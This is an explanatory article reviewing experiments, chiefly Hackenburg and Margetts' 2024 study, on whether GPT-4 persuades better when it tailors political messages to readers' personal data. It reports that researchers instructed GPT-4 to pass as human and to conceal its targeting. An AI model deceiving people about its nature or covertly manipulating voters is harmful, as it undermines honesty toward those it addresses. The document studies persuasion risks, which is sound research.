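# Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) on political microtargeting with large language models

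## Why was AI expected to make political microtargeting more powerful?

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, is a study of whether an AI system persuades people better on political issues when it knows who they are. They ran an online experiment with 8,587 people in the United States and published it in PNAS in June 2024. GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available AI model, wrote messages that shifted opinion, but those tailored to the individual reader were no more persuasive on average than those written for a general audience.

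Political microtargeting means choosing or writing a political message for a person or small group based on data about them. A campaign first has to learn something about the person, such as age, party or religion, and then needs a message to match. Changing what a message says to suit its recipient is called tailoring, or personalization. The introduction to *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), an interview with Hackenburg and Margetts, gives an example in which a liberal, non-religious 28-year-old woman with a college degree receives one message and a religious, conservative 61-year-old man who stopped at high school receives a very different one.

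Learning about people was fairly easy before the current generation of AI. Hackenburg notes in the interview that most well-funded campaigns keep records of age, gender, location, occupation, education, political leaning, past voting and donations. Consultancies and technology companies can add estimates of personality, views on particular issues and browsing history. They can infer much of this without asking. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a review of 327 studies which concluded that personal data reliably reveal many demographic traits. It also cites an experiment in which a computer given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged that person's personality more accurately than a spouse did. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a later study in which language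 models inferred political preferences from a single tweet.

Writing the messages used to be the expensive part of microtargeting. Five yes-or-no attributes divide an electorate into 32 kinds of reader, and ten divide it into 1,024. No campaign employs enough copywriters to address each kind separately on every issue, so in practice a campaign would make a handful of advertisements and decide who should see which. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to write and converse, seemed to remove this limit because it can write a new message for each reader in seconds and at almost no cost. Simchon and colleagues showed that this takes little work. They gave two OpenAI models a short definition of "openness to experience", a personality trait, and asked them to rephrase existing political ads to appeal to people high or low on it. A second program then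 estimated which kind of reader each new version would attract, so the checking also needed little human work. Hackenburg and Margetts also report that experts worry that people with little money or technical skill could now run personalized propaganda of unprecedented quality and scale.

### Cambridge Analytica and "superhuman persuasion"

Political microtargeting had a bad reputation long before anyone could automate it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, took data from about 50 million Facebook users and used it to target political ads during the 2016 US presidential election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed the firm could move voters from one candidate to another by inferring their personalities from their online behavior and exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The firm closed in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations. A British parliamentary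 committee called targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices "more invasive than obviously false information".

The scandal showed that a company could collect the data, but nobody knows whether the messages changed any votes. Simchon and colleagues describe the firm's real impact as "difficult to ascertain" and its claims as most likely exaggerated. Measuring the effect would require comparing the voters the firm targeted with similar voters it didn't, and knowing how both groups voted. David Rand, an MIT professor who studies persuasion, describes the general problem in *Study*, a 2023 article from the university's press office, MIT News. An advertiser selling widgets on Facebook finds out who bought one and can adjust its targeting, whereas a campaign has great trouble getting reliable information about what voters think and how they vote.

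LLMs revived the fear of microtargeting and added a new one, that AI might be better at persuading than people are. On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Altman gave no evidence or timeline, and did not mention elections or personal data. An AI could in principle become superhumanly persuasive by finding better arguments for everyone, without tailoring them. But the remark came shortly before a year in which more than four billion people were expected to vote, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite it as a sign that industry leaders considered persuasiveness one of the main safety concerns.

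### When tailoring can pay

People who fear automated microtargeting assume that a message tailored to its recipient persuades better than a good general one. This is true only if different messages persuade different people. Researchers call this variation in response treatment effect heterogeneity.

Suppose a campaign wants support for a new railway line. It has one message about jobs and another about shorter journeys, and its audience is half younger voters and half older voters. The table shows the rise in support, in percentage points, that each message would produce.

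| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: jobs message | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Case 1: journeys message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Case 2: jobs message | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Case 2: journeys message | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

In case 1, the jobs message works better on both groups, so a campaign that tailors its messages by age will send the jobs message to everyone. It gains 5 points, the same as a campaign that sends everyone the jobs message without using age data. Younger voters respond more strongly to both messages, but tailoring helps only if the groups differ in which message works best on them.

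In case 2, the best single message to send to everybody is still the one about jobs, which brings 4.5 percentage points on average. Tailoring sends the jobs message to the young (6 points) and the journeys message to the old (5 points), for an average of 5.5, so the data add one percentage point. In general, the gain from tailoring is the average of each group's best result minus the best average result that any single message achieves.

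That difference can never be negative for a campaign that knows the numbers in the table, but real campaigns have to guess. If this one guessed wrong about both groups in case 2, it would gain only 2.5 points, compared with 4.5 from the generic message. If it picks the right message for each group with probability *p*, its expected gain is 2.5 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4.5 only when *p* is above two thirds. A campaign that is right 60% of the time does better than chance, but its expected gain is 4.3 points, still less than the generic message would bring.

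### What experiments had found before 2024

Much of the research on campaign advertising pointed towards case 1. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 49 real advertisements and 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either one or two of that week's campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote.

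The ads moved ratings of the candidate in the intended direction by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers looked for evidence that these small averages hid large effects on some viewers that were canceled out by effects on others, and found none. Democrats and Republicans differed in their response by less than 0.04 points, within the margin of error, and living in a closely contested state made even less difference. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones.

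Coppock and colleagues also suggest that selective publication may have made persuasion look more dependent on the audience in earlier research than it is. If journals had published only the statistically significant results in their series, readers would have seen four large effects on candidates' ratings, three of them in the wrong direction. Theorists could then have looked for special features of those ads and viewers to explain the effects, even though the results varied about as much as chance would produce in samples of that size.

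Their evidence has limits, though. The tests for variation between ads came fairly close to statistical significance, and the researchers do not claim that everyone responds identically. They also confine their conclusion to hard-fought presidential campaigns. By the autumn of 2016 most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. An ad about an unfamiliar policy may have a larger effect, and that effect may vary more from person to person.

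Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, studied policies of that kind and found an advantage for targeting. Their main test, in 2022, had two phases. First they showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads for or against it. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income. They then trained a machine-learning model on the results, which showed which ads had persuaded which kinds of people. In the second phase they randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to different groups. A control group again got only the basic information. The others saw an ad picked at random, the single ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on someone like them, based on one to four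 of their personal characteristics.

The relevant comparison is with the single best ad, because it corresponds to the gain in the railway example. According to MIT News, matching ads to one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. That is a large relative gain, but the best ad's effect is usually modest. If the best ad raised support by 3 points, matched ads would raise it by about 5.

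Ads that a model chose using a person's ideology, age and moral values together were no more persuasive than ads it chose using a single trait. The advantage of targeting also varied a good deal between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment about a less common campaign situation. Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting was "clearly not mind control". He concluded that it was often worthwhile, but saw little evidence for the "micro" part.

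By January 2024, Simchon and colleagues judged that the evidence had shifted in favor of microtargeting. They cited the work by Tappin's group and a review of studies in which researchers had matched messages to their recipients. The review found a weak but real correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts likewise saw a growing consensus that microtargeting can work in some circumstances. So it was reasonable to expect that an AI that tailors messages would be somewhat more persuasive, but there was little reason to expect its persuasiveness to grow with every extra fact about the voter.

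### How well the models knew their audience

Tappin's group tested a different kind of targeting from the kind people feared from LLMs. The machine-learning model in their study chose among finished videos, using measurements from thousands of viewers. An LLM writes a new message for each reader, using a few facts about that reader and no measurements. It must rely on what it learned in training about groups such as older religious conservatives, and if that picture is wrong, it is in the same position as the railway campaign that guesses.

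In March 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave reason to think the picture was often wrong. The researchers asked nine language models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with how Americans had answered, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. Their score for the match runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how far apart the answers are. On a question with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model that is certain of the first option scores two thirds if everyone in the group chose the second, and zero if everyone chose the last.

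By default, most of the models matched American opinion about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. All the models represented some groups badly, including people over 65, the widowed and Mormons.

In the more telling test for microtargeting, the researchers told the models which group to imitate. They used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, tried three ways of describing the group to the model, and kept whichever worked best on each question. Most models improved, but modestly. They also tended to improve by about the same amount for every group, so they were still worst at imitating the same groups as before.

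One of OpenAI's newer models, text-davinci-003, also put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions, usually the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, its answers implied 99% approval of Joe Biden. Real Democrats disagree among themselves, so a message written for the typical Democrat may strike many of them as a caricature.

It is debatable how much this should have lowered expectations for GPT-4. Santurkar and colleagues tested older models, and they caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free writing. Summerfield and colleagues call such results unrepresentative of how people ordinarily use LLMs. Other researchers had found that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could reproduce the presidential preferences of some groups of Americans. Identifying what a group believes is also a different skill from identifying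 which argument would change its mind, and a model might have only one of these skills. Hackenburg and Margetts described the abilities of LLMs in this area as "uncertain, untested, and poorly understood", and in July 2023 they tested GPT-4 on live participants.

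## What did the experiment do, and what did it find?

Hackenburg and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All were adults in the United States who spoke English as their first language, and the researchers balanced the sample by sex. Each person first reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. The researchers chose these attributes partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases.

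The researchers' web application then selected one of four political positions at random. The positions concerned sanctions on China, support for NATO, renewable energy and digital privacy, with the last opposing stronger privacy rights. For nine in ten participants, the application prompted GPT-4 to write an argument of about 200 words for the selected position on the spot. Each of these participants read the argument and then answered five questions that measured support for the position. The remaining tenth answered the questions without reading an argument, to provide a baseline.

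The final dataset included 8,587 people. Roughly 412 others, about 4%, left before answering the questions. The researchers checked whether these dropouts could have distorted the results, for example because one kind of message annoyed people into quitting, and concluded that dropouts could not explain their findings.

### The four conditions

The application randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. The numbers of people in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the assignment probabilities.

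| Condition | Probability | People | What the participant read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.10 | 860 | Nothing |
| Generic message | 0.16 | 1,370 | A message that GPT-4 wrote without data about the reader |
| False targeting | 0.10 | 860 | A message for someone with attributes the reader did not have |
| Accurate targeting | 0.64 | 5,500 | A message for someone with the reader's true attributes |

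The accurate targeting group is so large because the researchers split it into five equal subgroups of about 1,100 people. Depending on the subgroup, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's attributes, which the application picked at random. In the false targeting group, the number of attributes varied over the same range, but the attributes were wrong.

The paper calls the generic condition "best message", which can mislead. Tappin's group had tested its ads beforehand to find the best one, but nobody tested these generic messages. GPT-4 wrote each one to persuade "a person", so the baseline for tailoring was easier to beat than in the earlier study.

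Comparing generic messages with the control group shows whether GPT-4 can persuade people at all. Comparing accurate targeting with generic messages shows whether a campaign would gain by giving GPT-4 personal data and telling it to use them. Comparing accurate with false targeting tests more narrowly whether the accuracy of the data matters. GPT-4 had the same instructions in both conditions, and only the accuracy of its information about the reader differed, so any difference in persuasion must come from the data and not from a general feature of tailored writing.

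In both targeting conditions, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was a political persuasion expert "specializing in microtargeting techniques", listed the attributes of "Person X", and asked it to choose its arguments, tone and style to suit that person. They also told it not to mention the attributes directly, so that readers would not realize it had information about them. For generic messages, they described GPT-4 only as a persuasion expert and left out that restriction. In every condition, they told it to pass for human. They hid the AI authorship and the targeting because they wanted the largest effects they could get, and people tend to think less of a message when they know that an AI wrote it or that someone has targeted them.

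### Which messages persuaded people

The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised average support compared with the control group. Each P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

| Issue | Generic | Accurate | False | P, accurate vs generic | P, accurate vs false |
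|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | 0.171 | 0.997 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | <0.001 | 0.082 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | <0.042 | <0.001 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.547 | 0.818 |
| All issues | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | 0.226 | 0.152 |

Generic messages raised support by 6 to 12 points on three of the four issues. Hackenburg and Margetts point out that a single message increased support for the position against stronger privacy rights by nearly 50%. This relative increase is large because few people held the position to start with. Support rose by 8 points, which is nearly 50% only if it began at about 17.

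Tailored messages also persuaded people, but on average they were slightly less persuasive than generic ones. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was significant for messages about China and NATO, where tailoring reduced the persuasive effect by about 40% and 33% respectively. Generic messages were about twice as persuasive as falsely targeted ones, a significant difference (P = 0.016).

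None of the messages moved opinion much on renewable energy, probably because support was already extremely high. This issue pulls the overall averages down because the researchers gave more weight to issues with more precise estimates. It does not explain why tailoring failed to help, since excluding it widens the unweighted average gap between accurately targeted and generic messages to 1.9 points, still in favor of the generic ones.

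The researchers registered their questions and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They departed from the plan by adjusting for people's party, ideology and political knowledge, and report that this did not change the overall results. In September 2024, Summerfield and colleagues, including Hackenburg, recalculated the results of every randomized trial they knew of as simple differences between group averages. Three of these trials had measured how targeted AI messages changed people's attitudes, and none showed a significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages.

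### More data, different data and different readers

Giving GPT-4 more information about the reader did not clearly make its messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that each extra attribute added 0.13 percentage points to a message's effect (P = 0.20), or about one point in total when going from one attribute to nine. The estimate was highest for China sanctions, at 0.37 points, and negative for NATO, at −0.27, but it was not significant for any issue. They also found no significant difference when they directly compared messages based on one attribute with messages based on nine (P = 0.805).

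Which attributes GPT-4 had did not seem to matter either. Messages that drew on party were no more or less persuasive than those that drew on age, religion or any other attribute, on any single issue or overall (P = 0.689). The researchers did not test whether particular combinations, such as age and gender together, work better than either attribute alone would suggest.

They also tested whether tailoring worked better on some kinds of people. They found no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. This is weak evidence that campaigns should tailor messages for older voters. With six traits tested, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four, if the tests are independent. Also, as in the first railway example, one group's stronger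 response does not by itself mean that tailoring is worthwhile.

Readers noticed the tailoring a little. After giving their views on the issue, participants said who they thought would find the message most persuasive. Those who had read an accurately targeted message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic messages to answer that it would be someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Readers of falsely targeted messages were 2.8 percentage points more likely than readers of accurately targeted ones to answer that it would be someone "very different". Most participants thought all the messages would persuade a broad range of readers.

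These differences are small enough to raise doubts about how much GPT-4 tailored its messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, their answer to a critical letter, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) call the evidence of personalization marginal, though statistically significant. But they had instructed GPT-4 to keep the tailoring from showing, so some of the faintness was intended. Participants were also 3 points more likely to attribute a message to an AI when it was accurately targeted than when it was generic (P = 0.012), so the tailoring did not make the messages seem more human.

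### What the null result rules out

A P value of 0.226 means that chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but it doesn't show how large a benefit from tailoring the experiment could have missed. A 95% confidence interval shows this better, because it gives the range of true differences compatible with the data by the usual statistical standard. The intervals below are approximations calculated for this reference from the published P values.

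The statisticians Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, give the method. It starts by converting the P value into *z*, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero:

*z* = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln *P*)

The estimated difference between accurate targeting and generic messages is 4.83 − 6.20, or −1.37 points. A *P* value of 0.226 corresponds to a *z* of about 1.22, so one standard error is 1.37 divided by 1.22, or about 1.13 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.2 points, in each direction. The same steps give the other two intervals.

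| Comparison | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate minus generic | −1.4 | −3.6 to +0.8 |
| Accurate minus false | +1.7 | −0.6 to +4.0 |
| Generic minus false | +3.1 | +0.6 to +5.6 |

A large average gain from tailoring is therefore unlikely, at least with this model and these instructions. The top of the first interval is a gain of less than a point, about a seventh of a generic message's effect. If tailoring had the 70% advantage that Tappin's group found for matching finished ads to one characteristic, it would have added more than 4 points. The bottom of the interval is a loss of more than half the generic message's effect, so tailoring could also have made the messages much less persuasive.

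In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Margetts said that technology leaders had made "grand claims" about microtargeting by LLMs and that the research went "some way towards challenging" them. Her assessment seems about right for claims of a dramatic advantage, but the experiment could not have detected a gain of half a point, which could still interest a campaign that pays almost nothing per message.

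The interval also averages over issues with different results. On digital privacy alone, the same method gives a range of −0.7 to +4.0 points, so tailoring may have helped a good deal there. On China it clearly hurt. The differences on the four issues range from +1.65 to −4.65 points, which makes it doubtful that tailoring had the same true effect on all of them. Combining the differences on the assumption that it did gives a narrower interval just below zero, which would make tailoring slightly worse than generic writing.

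The evidence on the number of attributes is less precise. If each attribute adds the same amount, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-4 is given nine attributes instead of one. Hackenburg and Margetts were justified in reporting limited evidence that more data help, but their results don't rule out a useful gain.

### True data can help even when tailoring does not

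GPT-4 was given different instructions in the generic condition, so whether tailoring beats a generic message and whether accurate data help are separate questions that can have different answers. On NATO, accurate data helped a great deal, but tailored messages did not beat generic ones. Messages targeted with accurate data raised support by 5.62 points, compared with 0.96 for those targeted with false data. Generic messages, written with simpler instructions and no facts about the reader, raised it by 8.37 points.

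This could happen if the instruction to tailor the message led GPT-4 to give less space to its strongest arguments. Suppose the best argument for NATO is that it prevents wars. If GPT-4 is told to persuade a religious 61-year-old, it might use half of its 200 words on tradition and shared values instead. Those words help somewhat if the reader fits that description, but they are wasted on a secular student and might even irritate them. Either way, the message has less room for the argument that would have persuaded both readers.

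On digital privacy, by contrast, tailored messages did somewhat better than generic ones, though not significantly. They did equally well whether the data about the reader were true or false, so the advantage, if real, came from the instructions and not from knowing the reader.

Accurate targeting beat false targeting by 1.7 points across all issues, but this gap may partly reflect harm from the false data, which could be worse than no data if they led GPT-4 to write for the wrong person. Measuring what true data add would require a generic condition with otherwise identical instructions. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) later used such a design for charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, where the generic condition left out only the request to tailor and the description of the audience.

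### Why didn't tailoring help?

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best case for a policy may rest on points that appeal to almost everyone, so personal data add little. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, as Santurkar's team had found older models were. Or it may have identified a group's most common opinion but written as if every member held it, which would make its messages stereotyped. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further, and there is some evidence that this pushes models towards a single typical view for each group.

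When the paper came out, Hackenburg said in an interview that either text-based microtargeting is not very effective, or GPT-4 cannot do it well when researchers use it this way.

The false-targeting results help to weigh these explanations. If the same arguments worked on everyone and GPT-4 used them whatever it knew about the reader, or if GPT-4 had no idea what different groups believe, true data would do no better than false data. On NATO, true data did better by nearly 5 points, so neither explanation can fully account for the results on that issue. Stereotyping fits them better, because a crude but roughly correct picture of the reader should beat a wrong one and could still lose to a good general argument. The possibility that the targeting instructions themselves made the messages less persuasive also fits better. On digital privacy, true and false data did equally well, so the simpler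 explanations are still possible. The researchers did not measure how well GPT-4 understood the groups it was writing for, which would have helped to decide between the explanations.

### Limits and the released data

Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one set of instructions. They expected that microtargeting might show an advantage with stronger models or other methods, so they suggest treating their result as a lower bound on what LLMs can do with it. That is a reasonable guess, but better models may also write better generic messages, so the advantage of tailoring may not grow.

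The experiment also tested only static messages, which participants read once before answering. Hackenburg thought it plausible, perhaps even likely, that personal data would help more in a longer conversation, where a model "has more room" to use it. The participants were also paying attention, whereas a political message online has to compete for attention, as Margetts noted.

The sample leaned liberal and Democratic, and people's existing views can affect how they respond to persuasion. The effect of tailoring did not differ significantly between parties, which is some reassurance but does not prove that a more conservative sample would have given the same result. People also disputed at the time whether OpenAI had changed GPT-4 in ways that made it worse at some tasks. OpenAI denied it, but the researchers could not rule out that the model had changed during their experiment.

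Hackenburg and Margetts published their data as GPTarget2024, a dataset with information on thousands of the tailored messages, so that others could check the results and use them as a baseline. They decided to share the application's code only with researchers whose requests they had considered case by case, because the application could already use a stranger's details to write a political message for that person, and a better model might one day make it more effective.

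## Does tailoring work better with other data, newer models or live conversation?

Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion, responded to the experiment in a letter that PNAS published with a reply in October 2024. They warned against taking the result as conclusive evidence that generative AI cannot make tailored messages more persuasive. They argued that GPT-4 had barely personalized its messages. They also said a null result was to be expected because GPT-4 had received "simple sociodemographics" rather than the "rich psychological characteristics", such as personality traits, that they use in their own research.

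Hackenburg and Margetts replied that they had never called tailoring ineffective and that they expected other experiments to find advantages. They had concluded only that personal data do not guarantee a more persuasive message. They agreed that the personalization was slight, but called the point about demographics "puzzling". Political scientists have linked party, race, age and gender to opinions and votes for decades, and campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike psychological ones.

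This is a good reason to test demographics first, but it leaves open whether psychological data would work better. Campaigns may be able to get such data too, since consultancies can estimate personality from online behavior.

### Messages written for a personality

The main evidence for Teeny and Matz's view comes from their own earlier work. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people with opposite personalities, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone reserved and quiet. Participants saw both ads and rated which they preferred and how strongly. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and the researchers found similar matches for openness and conscientiousness,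 but not for agreeableness. Across all seven studies, 30 of the 33 effects they tested went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Each message addressed only one trait, which the researchers named or described in one sentence. When they tried giving ChatGPT a fuller profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person, so they went back to one trait. Their results suggest that the right single trait can be useful, but they are not evidence that a detailed psychological profile is.

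Simchon and colleagues also tested a single trait, openness to experience. UK participants each rated how persuasive they found ten political ads, on a five-point scale, and gave higher ratings to ads that matched their own openness. The effect was small. It was less than half as large for ads rewritten by ChatGPT as for real Facebook ads, and it narrowly missed statistical significance for ads by the older GPT-3.

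Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when ads reach many people. They estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates an ad above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, whether or not that person changes their mind about the issue or changes their vote.

### Why a convincing message may not change minds

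How persuasive people find a message can easily differ from how much it changes their attitudes. A committed environmentalist may find a climate appeal about fairness excellent but keep exactly the same opinion. A skeptic may find the appeal irritating but remember one fact from it and become slightly more supportive. Tailoring could widen this gap, since people enjoy agreeing with a message that repeats their own values. Showing two ads side by side adds another problem, because people can prefer one even if neither changes what they think.

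Simchon and colleagues defend persuasiveness ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. Ratings are therefore informative, but they account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people came to view a message more favorably without changing their attitudes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, describes an experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved perceptions of the system but not persuasion.

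Matz and colleagues used other outcomes in their later studies, with weaker results. In one, participants said how much they would pay for an iPhone, and each standard deviation of extraversion added $33 to that amount when the ad was written for extraverts. In another, more liberal participants said they would donate about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose climate speeches appealed to liberal rather than conservative values. The researchers then ran a stricter, preregistered study in which each person saw only one message on each topic. People still rated matching messages as more effective, but were not willing to pay or donate significantly more.

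None of these studies measured support for a policy before and after a message. Most of them also compared messages that matched the reader with messages that matched somebody else, which cannot show whether a campaign should tailor at all. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, for example, NATO messages that matched the reader were more persuasive than mismatched ones but less persuasive than generic ones.

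Only the last of Matz and colleagues' studies compared tailored messages with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote an ad for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait. Those who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was not significant. This is evidence that a tailored message can work better than a generic one, although it concerns hypothetical spending on a holiday.

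### Does conversation make personal data more useful?

Hackenburg had suggested that a model might make better use of personal data in a longer exchange. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their demographics, party and ideology. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and asked the other questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to reconsider.

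Most of these approaches shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, and the questioning approach was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also can't show whether personal data helps in conversation, because GPT-4 had the participant's background when it argued directly and there was no matching conversation without it.

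Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the messages really differed, which bears on Teeny and Matz's complaint. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. Tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped when the researchers reduced each text to a one-sentence summary of its main argument. GPT-4 seems to have presented much the same argument differently to different people. In the railway example, tailoring works because the argument itself changes, and changing only the tone might achieve much less.

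### What the 81.2% figure means

The best-known result in favor of tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They randomly paired Americans with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute written debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They also randomly assigned each participant a side to defend. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

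The table shows how each type of opponent changed the odds that a participant would come to agree more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

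The 81.2% therefore compares an AI that had personal data with humans who did not, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. It is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. Salvi and colleagues convert it into a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two, excluding ties (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644).

Other researchers often report the figure as the benefit of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does so to support its claim of a consensus that personalization is decisive. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, likewise wrote that LLMs were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographic information. Their own debate experiment included a tailored condition, but with 33 participants it is too small to show much about tailoring.

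Measuring the benefit of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, or a 48.7% increase in the odds. The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that this P value was a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. They now say that this comparison cannot establish an advantage for personalization.

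The estimate still favors tailoring, and with about 150 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If tailoring did help, it is unclear why. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful differences in writing style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments, and suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had information about its opponent.

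### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) had far more statistical power. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. The simplest was to put the person's initial opinion, and their written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. Another was to train models further on persuasive conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant. The most elaborate used a reward model, a second AI system trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. It chose from at least 12 possible replies at each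 turn and, in the personalized version, used all the data about the person to do so.

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization contributed about a twentieth of that. Other changes mattered more:

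| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with basic instructions | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, on two open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
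| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

The researchers attribute the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o to OpenAI's post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Another kind of post-training, the reward model, added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, little more than personalization did.

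This is strong evidence against a large hidden benefit from better political data, because a person's own reasons for an opinion should be more useful to a persuader than their age or religion. The results for moral reframing, which means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, also cast doubt on the psychological approach. Models told to use this technique were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. However, the study did not test personality traits, and its newest models date from early 2025.

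The comparison also understates how much models adapt to people, because a chatbot with no data in advance can still answer someone's objections as they raise them. The 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing more about the person before the conversation starts. Some of the advantage of conversation over static text may come from this adaptation, though conversations were also longer and gave the models more room for facts.

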